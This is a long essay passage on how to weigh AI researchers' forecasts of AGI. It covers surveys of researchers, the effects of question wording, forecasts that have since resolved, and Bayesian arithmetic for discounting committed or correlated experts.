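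Accusations of bias against safety researchers can easily go too far. Some critics say these researchers' jobs depend on the danger being high. But AI developers gain if the public thinks the danger is low, so the same argument would discredit a developer's forecast of low danger. It would also discredit anyone who studies climate change or nuclear war. Someone who mainly wanted money or fame would have many better options than AI safety, although status among colleagues is a more plausible incentive. Selection also complicates comparisons between safety researchers and professional forecasters. If forecasters who come to fear AI leave to work on its safety, those who remain will be less worried than the profession was before, just as the 800 students who stayed out of AI ended up with later dates.

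Opponents can also share an incentive. The head of an LLM company and the founder of a rival that rejects LLMs disagree about the method, but both have to persuade investors that results will come soon. Their agreement that AGI is near is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who don't need to raise money.

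## What surveys of AI researchers show

Reporters can find a prominent researcher for either side of the dispute, but surveys can show how many researchers share each view. Surveys also allow comparisons between people in different fields and jobs, which can't be made from the careers of a few founders and critics.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The most quoted figure is that 76 percent of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI (Landymore, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*). AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to report on 17 topics, and they also surveyed the society's wider community. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded, of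 whom 67 percent were academics and 19 percent were corporate researchers. About a fifth of respondents were students, and just over half worked in North America.

Press accounts narrowed the question to language models. The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said respondents doubted "the scaling up of large language models". But the question's phrase, "current AI approaches", also covers the methods that train robots and game-playing systems. It doesn't specify whether reasoning models, which OpenAI had first released only months before, counted as current.

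The finding that 76 percent doubted scaling probably rests on fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent, about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent, about 150, answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Many percentages in the ethics chapter are exact multiples of 1/160, which suggests that 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the margin of error is at most about seven points, so a large majority still doubted scaling. The bigger concern is that people who chose to answer questions about AGI may differ from those who skipped them.

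The overall figure of 76 percent also can't show whether researchers' views on scaling differ by employer. If the people who answered had the same mix of jobs as the whole sample, the result could mean that every corporate researcher thought scaling would work and 94 percent of everyone else doubted it. It could also mean that every corporate researcher doubted it, along with 70 percent of everyone else.

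The responses to the questions on embodied systems hint that researchers' fields affect their views. Of those who answered, 74 percent said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 75 percent agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. They may overrate their own subject, or they may have chosen it because they thought it important. We don't know how the 69 percent of respondents who did not answer these questions would have responded.

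### Language researchers and their guesses about one another

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asking about disputed statements in the field. One was a strong version of the scaling view, that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP, given the compute and data that could exist this century. Respondents had to lean one way or the other unless they considered the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer.

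Only 17 percent of those who took a side agreed. Michael and colleagues had also asked everyone to guess how many would agree, and the average guess was 47 percent, the largest gap for any question in the survey. Respondents guessed in bands 20 points wide, but that can't explain a 30-point error. People who said they were completely confident in their guesses were less accurate, missing by 20.9 points on average across all the questions, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident.

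The respondents were active researchers, yet they thought their field was evenly split on a view that only a minority held. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most researchers thought. A forecaster who says that "everyone in the field" expects scaling to work, or to fail, is also giving an impression, so it helps to ask for survey figures.

Other answers show that many respondents doubted the scaling view at the time. Of those who took a side, 72 percent said the field focused too much on scale. Half thought that explicit representations of language structure, such as grammatical analyses, would be necessary for some important problems. And 61 percent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. This forecast surprised Michael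 and colleagues because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet that condition. Four years later, the leading models are still networks that learn from text without a built-in grammar, though the forecast is for 2030.

The sample has limits. The published results cover only 327 of the 480 people who finished the survey, those who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They are about 5 percent of the researchers who met that standard. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents, compared with 35 percent of the field's main professional society. More than a third had heard of the survey on Twitter.

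Of the survey's respondents, 73 percent worked in academia and 22 percent in industry, which allows a rough comparison of the two groups. They differed most on whether private firms had too much influence on the field. In academia 82 percent thought so, compared with 58 percent in industry. Michael and colleagues express such differences as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. This one was −0.25, the strongest between any personal characteristic and any answer.

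The correlation between working in industry and believing in scaling is not among the ten strongest the survey reports. The tenth is 0.19, so this correlation can be no stronger than that. If the answers are treated as a simple yes or no, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that about 30 percent of industry researchers agreed with the statement on scaling, compared with about 13 percent of the others. The survey therefore rules out a huge effect of employer but not a moderate one.

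Researchers' opinions about the influence of private firms predicted their opinions about scale better than whether they worked for a company did. Believing that private firms have too much influence correlated at 0.43 with believing that the field focuses too much on scale. Opinions also differed by region. In the United States, 61 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31 percent in Europe. That gap was wider than the one between academia and industry over the influence of private firms.

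### Which approaches would matter

A decade earlier, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers then at Oxford, had asked about methods directly. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined by the ability to do most human professions. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 answers.

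| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| A method currently completely unknown | 33% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |
| No method will ever contribute | 18% |

Neural networks, hardware and data are the ingredients of today's LLMs, but fewer than half of respondents selected each of them as a possible main contributor. The survey took place only months after AlexNet appeared. A third of respondents thought that something not yet discovered might be among the main contributors, which is close to the view that AI progress needs a theoretical breakthrough.

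The four groups had different backgrounds, yet they barely differed in their choice of approaches.

| Group | Replies | Median date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| The Greek association for AI | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The exception was whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in detail on a computer. At the AGI conferences 46 percent of respondents selected it, while none of the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom also looked for a link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave, for example whether those who considered robot bodies essential expected a longer wait, and found none worth reporting.

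The similarity between groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 26 people in one group and 29 in another, chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 26 percentage points. If 30 percent of the Greek researchers and 50 percent of the most-cited authors had chosen neural networks, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Müller and Bostrom grouped people by the conference or list they came from, not by the method they worked on, so their survey can't show whether neural network researchers favoured neural networks.

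As selection would predict, people who attended conferences on AGI expected high-level machine intelligence eight to ten years sooner than the other groups did. But participants in the philosophy conference, where Dreyfus had been a main speaker, were often critical of large claims for AI, and they still gave a date two years earlier than the most-cited technical authors did.

### How the wording moves the date

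The largest of these surveys, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could trace who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15 percent) responded.

For each milestone, the surveyors collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve through the three points, and averaged everyone's curves. The headline date is where the average curve crosses 50 percent, which can differ from the date a typical respondent would give. Suppose 45 percent of respondents are certain that a milestone will arrive by 2035 and the rest are certain it will come only after 2100. The average curve stays at 45 percent from 2035 to 2100, so the headline date falls in the next century. If another 10 percent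 of respondents joined the first group, the headline date would jump to the 2030s.

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when they could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should come close to being able to do every occupation. But the forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

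Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, could be automated, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have led them to think about the hardest cases.

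A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a given probability, as in "In how many years will there be a 50 percent chance?" The other half estimated the probability for a given number of years. The first group put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

These effects are at least as large as most differences between groups of people.

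| Comparison | Gap in the 50% date |
|---|---|
| Every occupation or every task (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | 69 years |
| Respondent supplies the probability or the year (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | 17 years |
| Survey of 2022 or of 2023, question on tasks (Grace and colleagues) | 13 years |
| First degree from elsewhere or from Asia (Grace and colleagues, 2023) | 11 years |
| Most-cited authors or AGI conferences (Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13) | 10 years |

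Members of the public show even stronger effects. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "one in so many", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they know the subject and are used to numbers.

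Grace and colleagues found that seniority had no significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, whether they divided people into four groups by years in the field or by number of citations. Each group had only 36 to 65 members, so the analysis could have missed a difference of several years between the groups' forecasts.

For a sample of respondents they also looked up whether each worked in industry or academia, and they report that this had no significant effect on forecasts either. But people in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This would hardly bias the overall date. If industry researchers are a quarter of the non-respondents and expect human-level AI ten years sooner than academics do, their underrepresentation shifts the average by less than a year. It matters more for comparing industry with academia, which needs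 a good number of people from each.

Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI might arrive. They know how AI research works, so their forecasts are informed guesses, but most of them are not specialists in forecasting its progress.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area, the one they knew best, had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the question about occupations. These projections ignore acceleration, although 60 percent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

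### The LEAP panel and a misread question

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and is due to run until 2028. The panel has over 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. For comparison, it also has 60 "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

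LEAP offers the most systematic comparison by profession so far. The institute compared the expert groups in pairs on each question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the threshold used. The institute concluded that the groups largely predict similar futures, which counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical of AI and AI company staff are optimistic.

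The small excess over 20 is hard to interpret because the same people answered every question, so one unusually optimistic group can produce many significant results at once. The comparison also provides little evidence about the employers in dispute, because only 20 of the panel's 76 people from industry worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A group that small would have to differ from the other experts by more than 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

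The heads of AI companies did differ from the panel. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, while the panel's median forecast was that white-collar employment would grow by 2 percent by 2030. If staff resemble other experts and their chief executives do not, forecasts may depend on a person's position within a company, as MacKenzie's work on certainty suggests, rather than on the company itself.

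The institute initially misreported one of LEAP's best-known results. It described a slow, a moderate and a rapid course of AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute published as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

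The share of votes an expert expects a scenario to get can differ from the probability they give it. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, 90 percent of the panel would vote for the rapid scenario. If it doesn't, 15 percent would still vote for it, because people judge the same events differently. The expected share is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22.5 percent, more than twice the chance the expert gives to rapid progress.

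The institute chose this form so that it could score the forecasts against a vote in 2030 and reward accurate ones. It reworded the result in late 2025, after critics on an online forum pointed out the mistake. The correct statement is that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress, with AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots loading some dishwashers. Respondents who expected less than that had no better option than "slow". The institute replied that it had asked only for the best match. The question therefore can't show how many experts expected AI to stall.

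The institute's questions about particular events are easier to interpret, but their meaning can change when others describe them. The institute asked how likely AI was to "substantially assist" in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues describe the same forecasts as being about AI solving one of the problems.

### Forecasts that have resolved

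The median expert put the chance of that event at 60 percent. The most optimistic quarter of the panel gave at least 81 percent, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30 percent or less. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in November 2026, about a year after the institute published the forecasts and 14 years before the deadline. A 60 percent chance by 2040, spread evenly over 15 years, is about 6 percent a year, so an expert with the median view should have been surprised that it happened so soon. For the most pessimistic quarter, the yearly chance was at most 2.4 percent.

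The 2023 respondents were further off. As a group, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem without human help. Since their dates were all after 2023, they expected the mathematics in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Alpöge steered the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof does not strictly meet the condition, but Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm without human input. The several hundred respondents who received this question, out of nearly 3,000 surveyed, were about 20 years too late.

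The institute's 2022 tournament included 88 superforecasters and 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, so the two groups' forecasts can be compared. Three questions asked for the best AI score on a standard test by mid-2025. Another asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

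| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the experts gave the true outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This is some evidence that knowing a field helps, but the same gap could appear if people optimistic about AI were more likely to enter the field and AI then happened to advance quickly. The four results do little to separate these explanations, because progress was faster than expected in all four, for related reasons.

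None of these outcomes settles the dispute about scaling. The questions were about what AI would do and when, and the training methods behind the results of 2025 and 2026 changed in the meantime. Only AAAI and Michael et al. asked whether scaling would be enough, and neither set a date or defined the methods precisely enough to score the answers.

The survey answers are also old, and researchers' forecasts can change quickly. In the 14 months between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the previous six years, it had moved by only one. The 76 percent figure comes from AAAI's survey, which a mostly academic group answered by early 2025, nearly two years ago and before any of the mathematical results of 2026.

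### What would show an effect of field or employer

The evidence that researchers' field or employer affects their forecasts is weak. People who attend AGI conferences expect AGI somewhat sooner than others do, and academics and company researchers disagree about the influence of companies. Nobody has found a clear difference between employers in when researchers expect AGI or whether they think scaling is enough, but the samples were too small to detect a moderate difference. Hardly anyone has tested the more specific suspicion that researchers expect their own line of work to prove decisive.

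A good test of whether researchers' fields affect their forecasts would first identify each person's specialty from their published papers. It would then ask everyone how likely each of several obstacles, such as continual learning, visual perception and planning, is to prevent a defined milestone from being reached by a given date. For each obstacle, it would compare the answers of people who work on it with those of everyone else. If 30 percent of the people who work on continual learning called it the main bottleneck, compared with 12 percent of everyone else, and the other specialties showed the same pattern, then field affects forecasts.

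To have a good chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 30 percent, a survey needs about 290 people in each group. Michael and colleagues had about 70 respondents from industry. At Grace and colleagues' 15 percent response rate, getting 290 answers requires nearly 2,000 invitations per group, which is feasible for large specialties and for academics but difficult for the staff of any single AI company. Survey designers should also give different wordings to random halves of each group, since a change of wording can shift predicted dates by decades.

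A survey has to follow people as they change employer to separate the effect of a job from the reasons for taking it. LEAP is suited to this because it surveys the same members every month, but it is probably too small. If one in ten of its experts moves between a university and a company each year, only about 30 people would change sector annually, counting moves in both directions.

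## How to weigh a researcher's forecast as evidence

Most readers learn about the dispute over scaling from one researcher's remark in a headline, not from a survey. Before deciding how much the remark should change their opinion, they need to find out what the researcher said, when, and in answer to which question.

### Two quotations that came back in 2026

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* featured an earlier remark of his: "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough." The article called it "a blunt reality check on the path to superintelligent AI" and opened with doubts about whether LLMs can rival human intelligence. A reader who stopped there would think Altman believed that AI progress needs a theoretical advance.

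Altman was talking about electricity, as the article's writer, Keumars Afifi-Sabet, explains. He made the remark at a Bloomberg event at Davos in January 2024, where he said that AI would consume vastly more power than people expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). Fortune (2024) quotes a longer version, in which the breakthrough is nuclear fusion or much cheaper solar power with storage. Someone who worries about powering data centres expects AI to keep using more compute, so the remark fits the scaling view better than the breakthrough view. Altman also had a financial interest in fusion. Reuters reported that he put $375 million of his own money into the fusion company Helion in 2021.

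Altman's statements about AI methods have changed. In 2023 he told students at Cambridge that LLMs still had a lot of potential but that AGI would very likely take another breakthrough, The Decoder reported. In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Marcus quotes this as "We now know how to build AGI", which makes the claim sound certain, and treats Altman's 2026 remark about an undiscovered architecture as a retreat from it. But a reader who watched the whole 2026 interview commented on Marcus's blog that Altman also said students then in their second year of university would graduate into a world with AGI. Altman may have counted reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024, as the breakthrough he had asked for in 2023.

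On 11 June 2024, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet* (2024), Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that excitement about LLMs had drawn resources away from everything else, and that OpenAI had led other laboratories to stop publishing their research. The same day, he and Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than a million dollars for solving his ARC puzzles. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) repeated the remark as a criticism of the industry's reliance on LLMs.

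Nobody can check that remark, because it concerns a world in which OpenAI behaved differently. But Chollet also made predictions in the same interview that people can check. He expected there to be more software engineers in mid-2029 than in 2024. When Patel asked whether AI would be on track for AGI if a model solved 80 percent of ARC within a year, Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes," provided that nobody had trained the model on material that tried to anticipate the test. With enough compute, OpenAI's o3 passed 80 percent in December 2024. But OpenAI had trained it on some of the public ARC puzzles, so Chollet and his critics can still argue about whether it met the condition.

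### What a non-specialist can learn about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who can't judge a technical question can choose sensibly between two experts who disagree about it. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), interests and biases, and track records.

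A novice usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, but can watch how each expert responds to the other's points. If one expert keeps answering objections and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show that someone is a practised debater. In the Chollet interview, Patel pointed out that Jack Cole had reached 35 percent on ARC with a small language model. Chollet replied that Cole kept training the model on each puzzle while it was solving it, which lifts one of the main limits of LLMs. Patel also asked when people would notice that an LLM was doing a programmer's job. Chollet said he would send it an ARC puzzle, and later "Probably on the first day", but he named no task from the job. A listener could have concluded in 2024 that his claims about ARC were better supported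 than his claims about jobs.

Credentials show that a person has mastered a field's methods, but not that they can predict where the field is going. Credentials also can't settle disagreements between equally distinguished researchers. For example, Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about how far LLMs can go.

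A researcher's interests are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to find. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole discipline shares, because asking a second member of the discipline won't reveal it. For example, a research community competing for money may habitually overstate its results to outsiders. The reader then has to consult someone in a neighbouring field that competes for the same money, and allow for that person's interest too.

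Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although using them seems to require knowing which past answers were right. His solution is that a novice may be unable to judge a claim today but able to check it later. In 2000, only specialists could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a particular day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to see whether it happens. The same is true of AI forecasts about visible results. In 2022, few people could judge whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but anyone could check once it had. AGI has not arrived, but the dates for a researcher's smaller predictions have often passed, so those predictions can be checked.

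### Experts with one big idea

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored forecasts he had collected over almost twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. Following an essay by Isaiah Berlin, he divided them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and are readier to doubt them. The hedgehogs forecast worse, and did worst on long-range questions within their own specialties, apparently because knowing more helped them build a stronger case for what they already believed. They also gave more extreme probabilities, and after a miss they more often maintained that they had been nearly right or merely early. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat both groups.

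Both sides of the scaling dispute have hedgehogs, forecasters who reason from one big idea. A researcher may expect compute to decide everything, or expect that nothing will work until machines learn as children do. Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs forecast worse is an average over political questions, and AI, unlike politics, has measured regularities such as scaling laws. A hedgehog can also hold the right idea, as Amodei largely did about compute in 2017. The useful test is whether the idea rules anything out. A critic who treats a model's failures as proof that scaling doesn't work, and its successes as memorisation, will reach the same verdict whatever happens.

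### The calculation

Suppose a reader starts with a 50 percent chance that a stated milestone needs a theoretical advance, then hears a committed critic of scaling say that it does. The reader judges that the critic would say "needed" with probability 0.95 if that were true and 0.85 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or 1.12. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.12 to 1:

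0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53 percent

If the critic says "not needed" instead, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15, and the chance that an advance is needed falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25 percent. An uncommitted expert might say "needed" with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If that expert says "needed," the chance rises to 70 percent, and if the expert says "not needed," it falls to 30 percent.

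The critic's two possible statements have such unequal effects because the reader expected one of them. Before the critic speaks, the reader gives "needed" a 90 percent chance and "not needed" a 10 percent chance. Weighted by those chances, the reader's two possible new estimates must average to the original one: 0.9 × 52.8 + 0.1 × 25 = 50. Otherwise, the reader should have changed their estimate before hearing anything. A statement the reader was almost certain to hear can therefore change their opinion only a little.

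The table shows how the result changes with the assumed probabilities, always starting from 50 percent.

| Researcher | Says "needed" if true | Says "needed" if false | Chance after "needed" | Chance after "not needed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the same whatever the facts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| Committed critic | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Critic who sometimes gives way | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |
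| Critic who often gives way | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Uncommitted expert | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 30% |
| Better-informed uncommitted expert | 0.85 | 0.15 | 85% | 15% |
| Committed supporter of scaling | 0.15 | 0.05 | 75% | 47% |

Raising the critic's 0.95 to 0.99 moves the chance after an expected statement only from 53 to 54 percent, but it moves the chance after the surprising statement, "not needed", from 25 to 6 percent. The result for a surprising statement is this sensitive because it depends on the ratio of two small numbers that nobody can estimate well. A reader can be confident that a critic's change of mind matters a great deal, but not about exactly how much.

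The effect of a forecast also depends on the reader's starting estimate. If the reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a theoretical advance is needed, the committed critic's prediction that one is needed raises that to 22 percent, and the uncommitted expert's raises it to 37. From 80 percent, the same predictions raise it to 82 and 90.

Medical research provides a real example similar to that of the committed critic. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Suppose the non-profit studies were right, the companies' drugs were no better than the ones non-profits studied, and company studies never condemned a good drug. Company studies then caught only 5/38, or 13 percent, of the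 poor drugs. A good drug would always get a favourable company study and a poor one would get one with probability 0.87, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.15. If companies mainly funded studies of their more promising drugs, they missed a smaller share of the poor ones, and a favourable result is stronger evidence.

For an AI researcher, the best source of such probabilities is a list of the researcher's past verdicts. For example, suppose a critic predicted whether scaling would manage each of ten tasks. Scaling failed at four, and the critic had predicted all four failures. It succeeded at six, but the critic had predicted failure for three of them. The critic therefore predicted failure with a frequency of 1.0 when scaling failed and 0.5 when it succeeded. With so few cases, it is safer to add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary incorrect verdict to each group, as Laplace's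 rule does, which gives 5/6 and 4/8. The likelihood ratio is then 1.67, so if the critic next says a theoretical advance is needed, a reader who thought this 50 percent likely should move to 62.5 percent.

### Testimony against interest

Courts and historians have long given extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest. The committed critic's 25 percent illustrates the arithmetic behind this practice. Applying it requires identifying the speaker's interest at the time, which may differ from the interest they are known for.

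Jerry Tworek, for example, joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on the project that became o1, the company's first reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he once thought that scaling reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. He now thinks that the method is less powerful than he believed, and that AGI also needs continual learning and perception across images, sound and text. The admission about reinforcement learning counts against his best-known work. If a reader thinks he would make it with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.15 if it were false, hearing it should raise the reader's confidence that it is true from 50 percent to 77 percent.

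But Tworek had left OpenAI by then to pursue riskier research, and he named new architectures and continual learning as possible directions. His claim that continual learning must come first therefore suits his next project. If he had an 80 percent chance of making the claim if it were true and a 60 percent chance if it were false, hearing it should raise a 50 percent credence only to 57 percent. Tworek also still expects AGI by 2029, so his view that it needs something new is not evidence that it is far off.

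Capital investment is also evidence, and Sarma and colleagues reasonably count it among the informative inputs to a forecast, because investors lose money if they are wrong. But a company can invest heavily without thinking success is likely. If it expects a trillion dollars from reaching AGI, spending $100 billion is profitable on average whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. The spending therefore shows that the company's leaders don't think scaling is hopeless, but they might put its chances at 15 percent or at 90. It is also weaker evidence of what executives believe because they are spending largely other people's money.

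### Many researchers who agree

When a second expert agrees with the first, the joint likelihood ratio is the first expert's ratio multiplied by this one:

P(second agrees | first said "needed", and it is true) / P(second agrees | first said "needed", and it is false)

Goldman uses the formula to show when a second opinion adds no evidence. A guru's blind follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is one. The ratio is also one for someone who repeats the guru 80 percent of the time in both cases. A second expert adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.75, the second opinion multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the uncommitted expert's 70 percent to 74 percent. A fully independent expert of the same quality would have raised it to 84 percent.

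One expert can be partly independent of another in two ways. The second expert may have their own evidence, such as a separate experiment, or may have tested the first expert's reasons against objections the first never considered. Two researchers who were persuaded by the same essay on the limits of LLMs meet neither condition.

For a large group, a formula from statistics gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth. Treat each opinion as the truth plus an error, where every error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r. Adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then dividing by n², gives the variance of the average opinion:

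(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

If n opinions each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average has the same variance, σ²/k, as the average of k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. The table shows k for the 475 opinions in AAAI's survey.

| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions that 475 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 475 |
| 0.01 | 83 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 |
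| 1 | 1 |

The number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/r, however many people take part. If the correlation r is 0.1, 100 researchers count as 9.2 independent opinions and 10,000 count as 10. Perhaps only 160 people answered AAAI's question on scaling, but this makes little difference because they would count as 9.5. Asking ten people with different training would help more than asking another thousand with the same training.

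Suppose each respondent is only slightly informative and would say "needed" with probability 0.55 if that is true and 0.45 if it is false. Starting from a probability of 50 percent, a split of 76 to 24 percent among 475 independent respondents would produce odds of more than a billion trillion to one, which is absurd for a vague question about the future. Counting the 475 as 9.8 opinions gives 74 percent, and counting them as 3.3 gives 59 percent. These last two figures are approximate, because the formula was built for averages and not for votes, but they show how much the result depends on r.

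Nobody has measured r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for forecasts of AI. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so r can't be close to one. It isn't close to zero either, because in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers predicted that AI would solve long-open mathematical problems about two decades later than it did. If their errors had been independent, they would have largely cancelled out.

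The formula also shows why a smaller group can outweigh a larger one, as Goldman argues. Thirty researchers who trained in one laboratory, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 1.9 independent opinions, while five researchers from five different fields, with a correlation of 0.05, count as 4.2.

### Objections to discounting

People readily guess at a forecaster's motives, but they do it badly. Commenters on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argued over Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate that AI would transform the world around 2050, which now looks late. One suspected that social pressure had settled her answer in advance, because a much earlier date would have sounded absurd. Another replied that Cotra had used the only study of algorithmic progress then available, so she had little choice. The first pointed out that when she later revised the forecast, she made about five separate changes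 that all brought the date forward, so she could have adjusted other numbers. A third had previously suspected the opposite bias, that people forecast early dates because they hope to live to see AGI. One commenter concluded that adjusting for motives is "easy to justify mentally, but also actively misleading", and preferred to judge statements and track records.

The objection is right about the method, and the calculation can accommodate it. The two probabilities describe how often someone would say "needed" if an advance is needed and if it isn't, and a reader can estimate them from a record of past verdicts without knowing the reasons behind those verdicts. Without a record, a reader who can't tell whether a researcher is committed should average the probabilities for the two possibilities. If the reader gives equal chances to the committed critic's 0.95 and 0.85 and the uncommitted expert's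 0.7 and 0.3, the averages are 0.825 and 0.575. Hearing "needed" then raises the reader's probability that an advance is needed from 50 percent to 59. Suspecting commitment without evidence therefore reduces the weight of the researcher's forecast but doesn't eliminate it.

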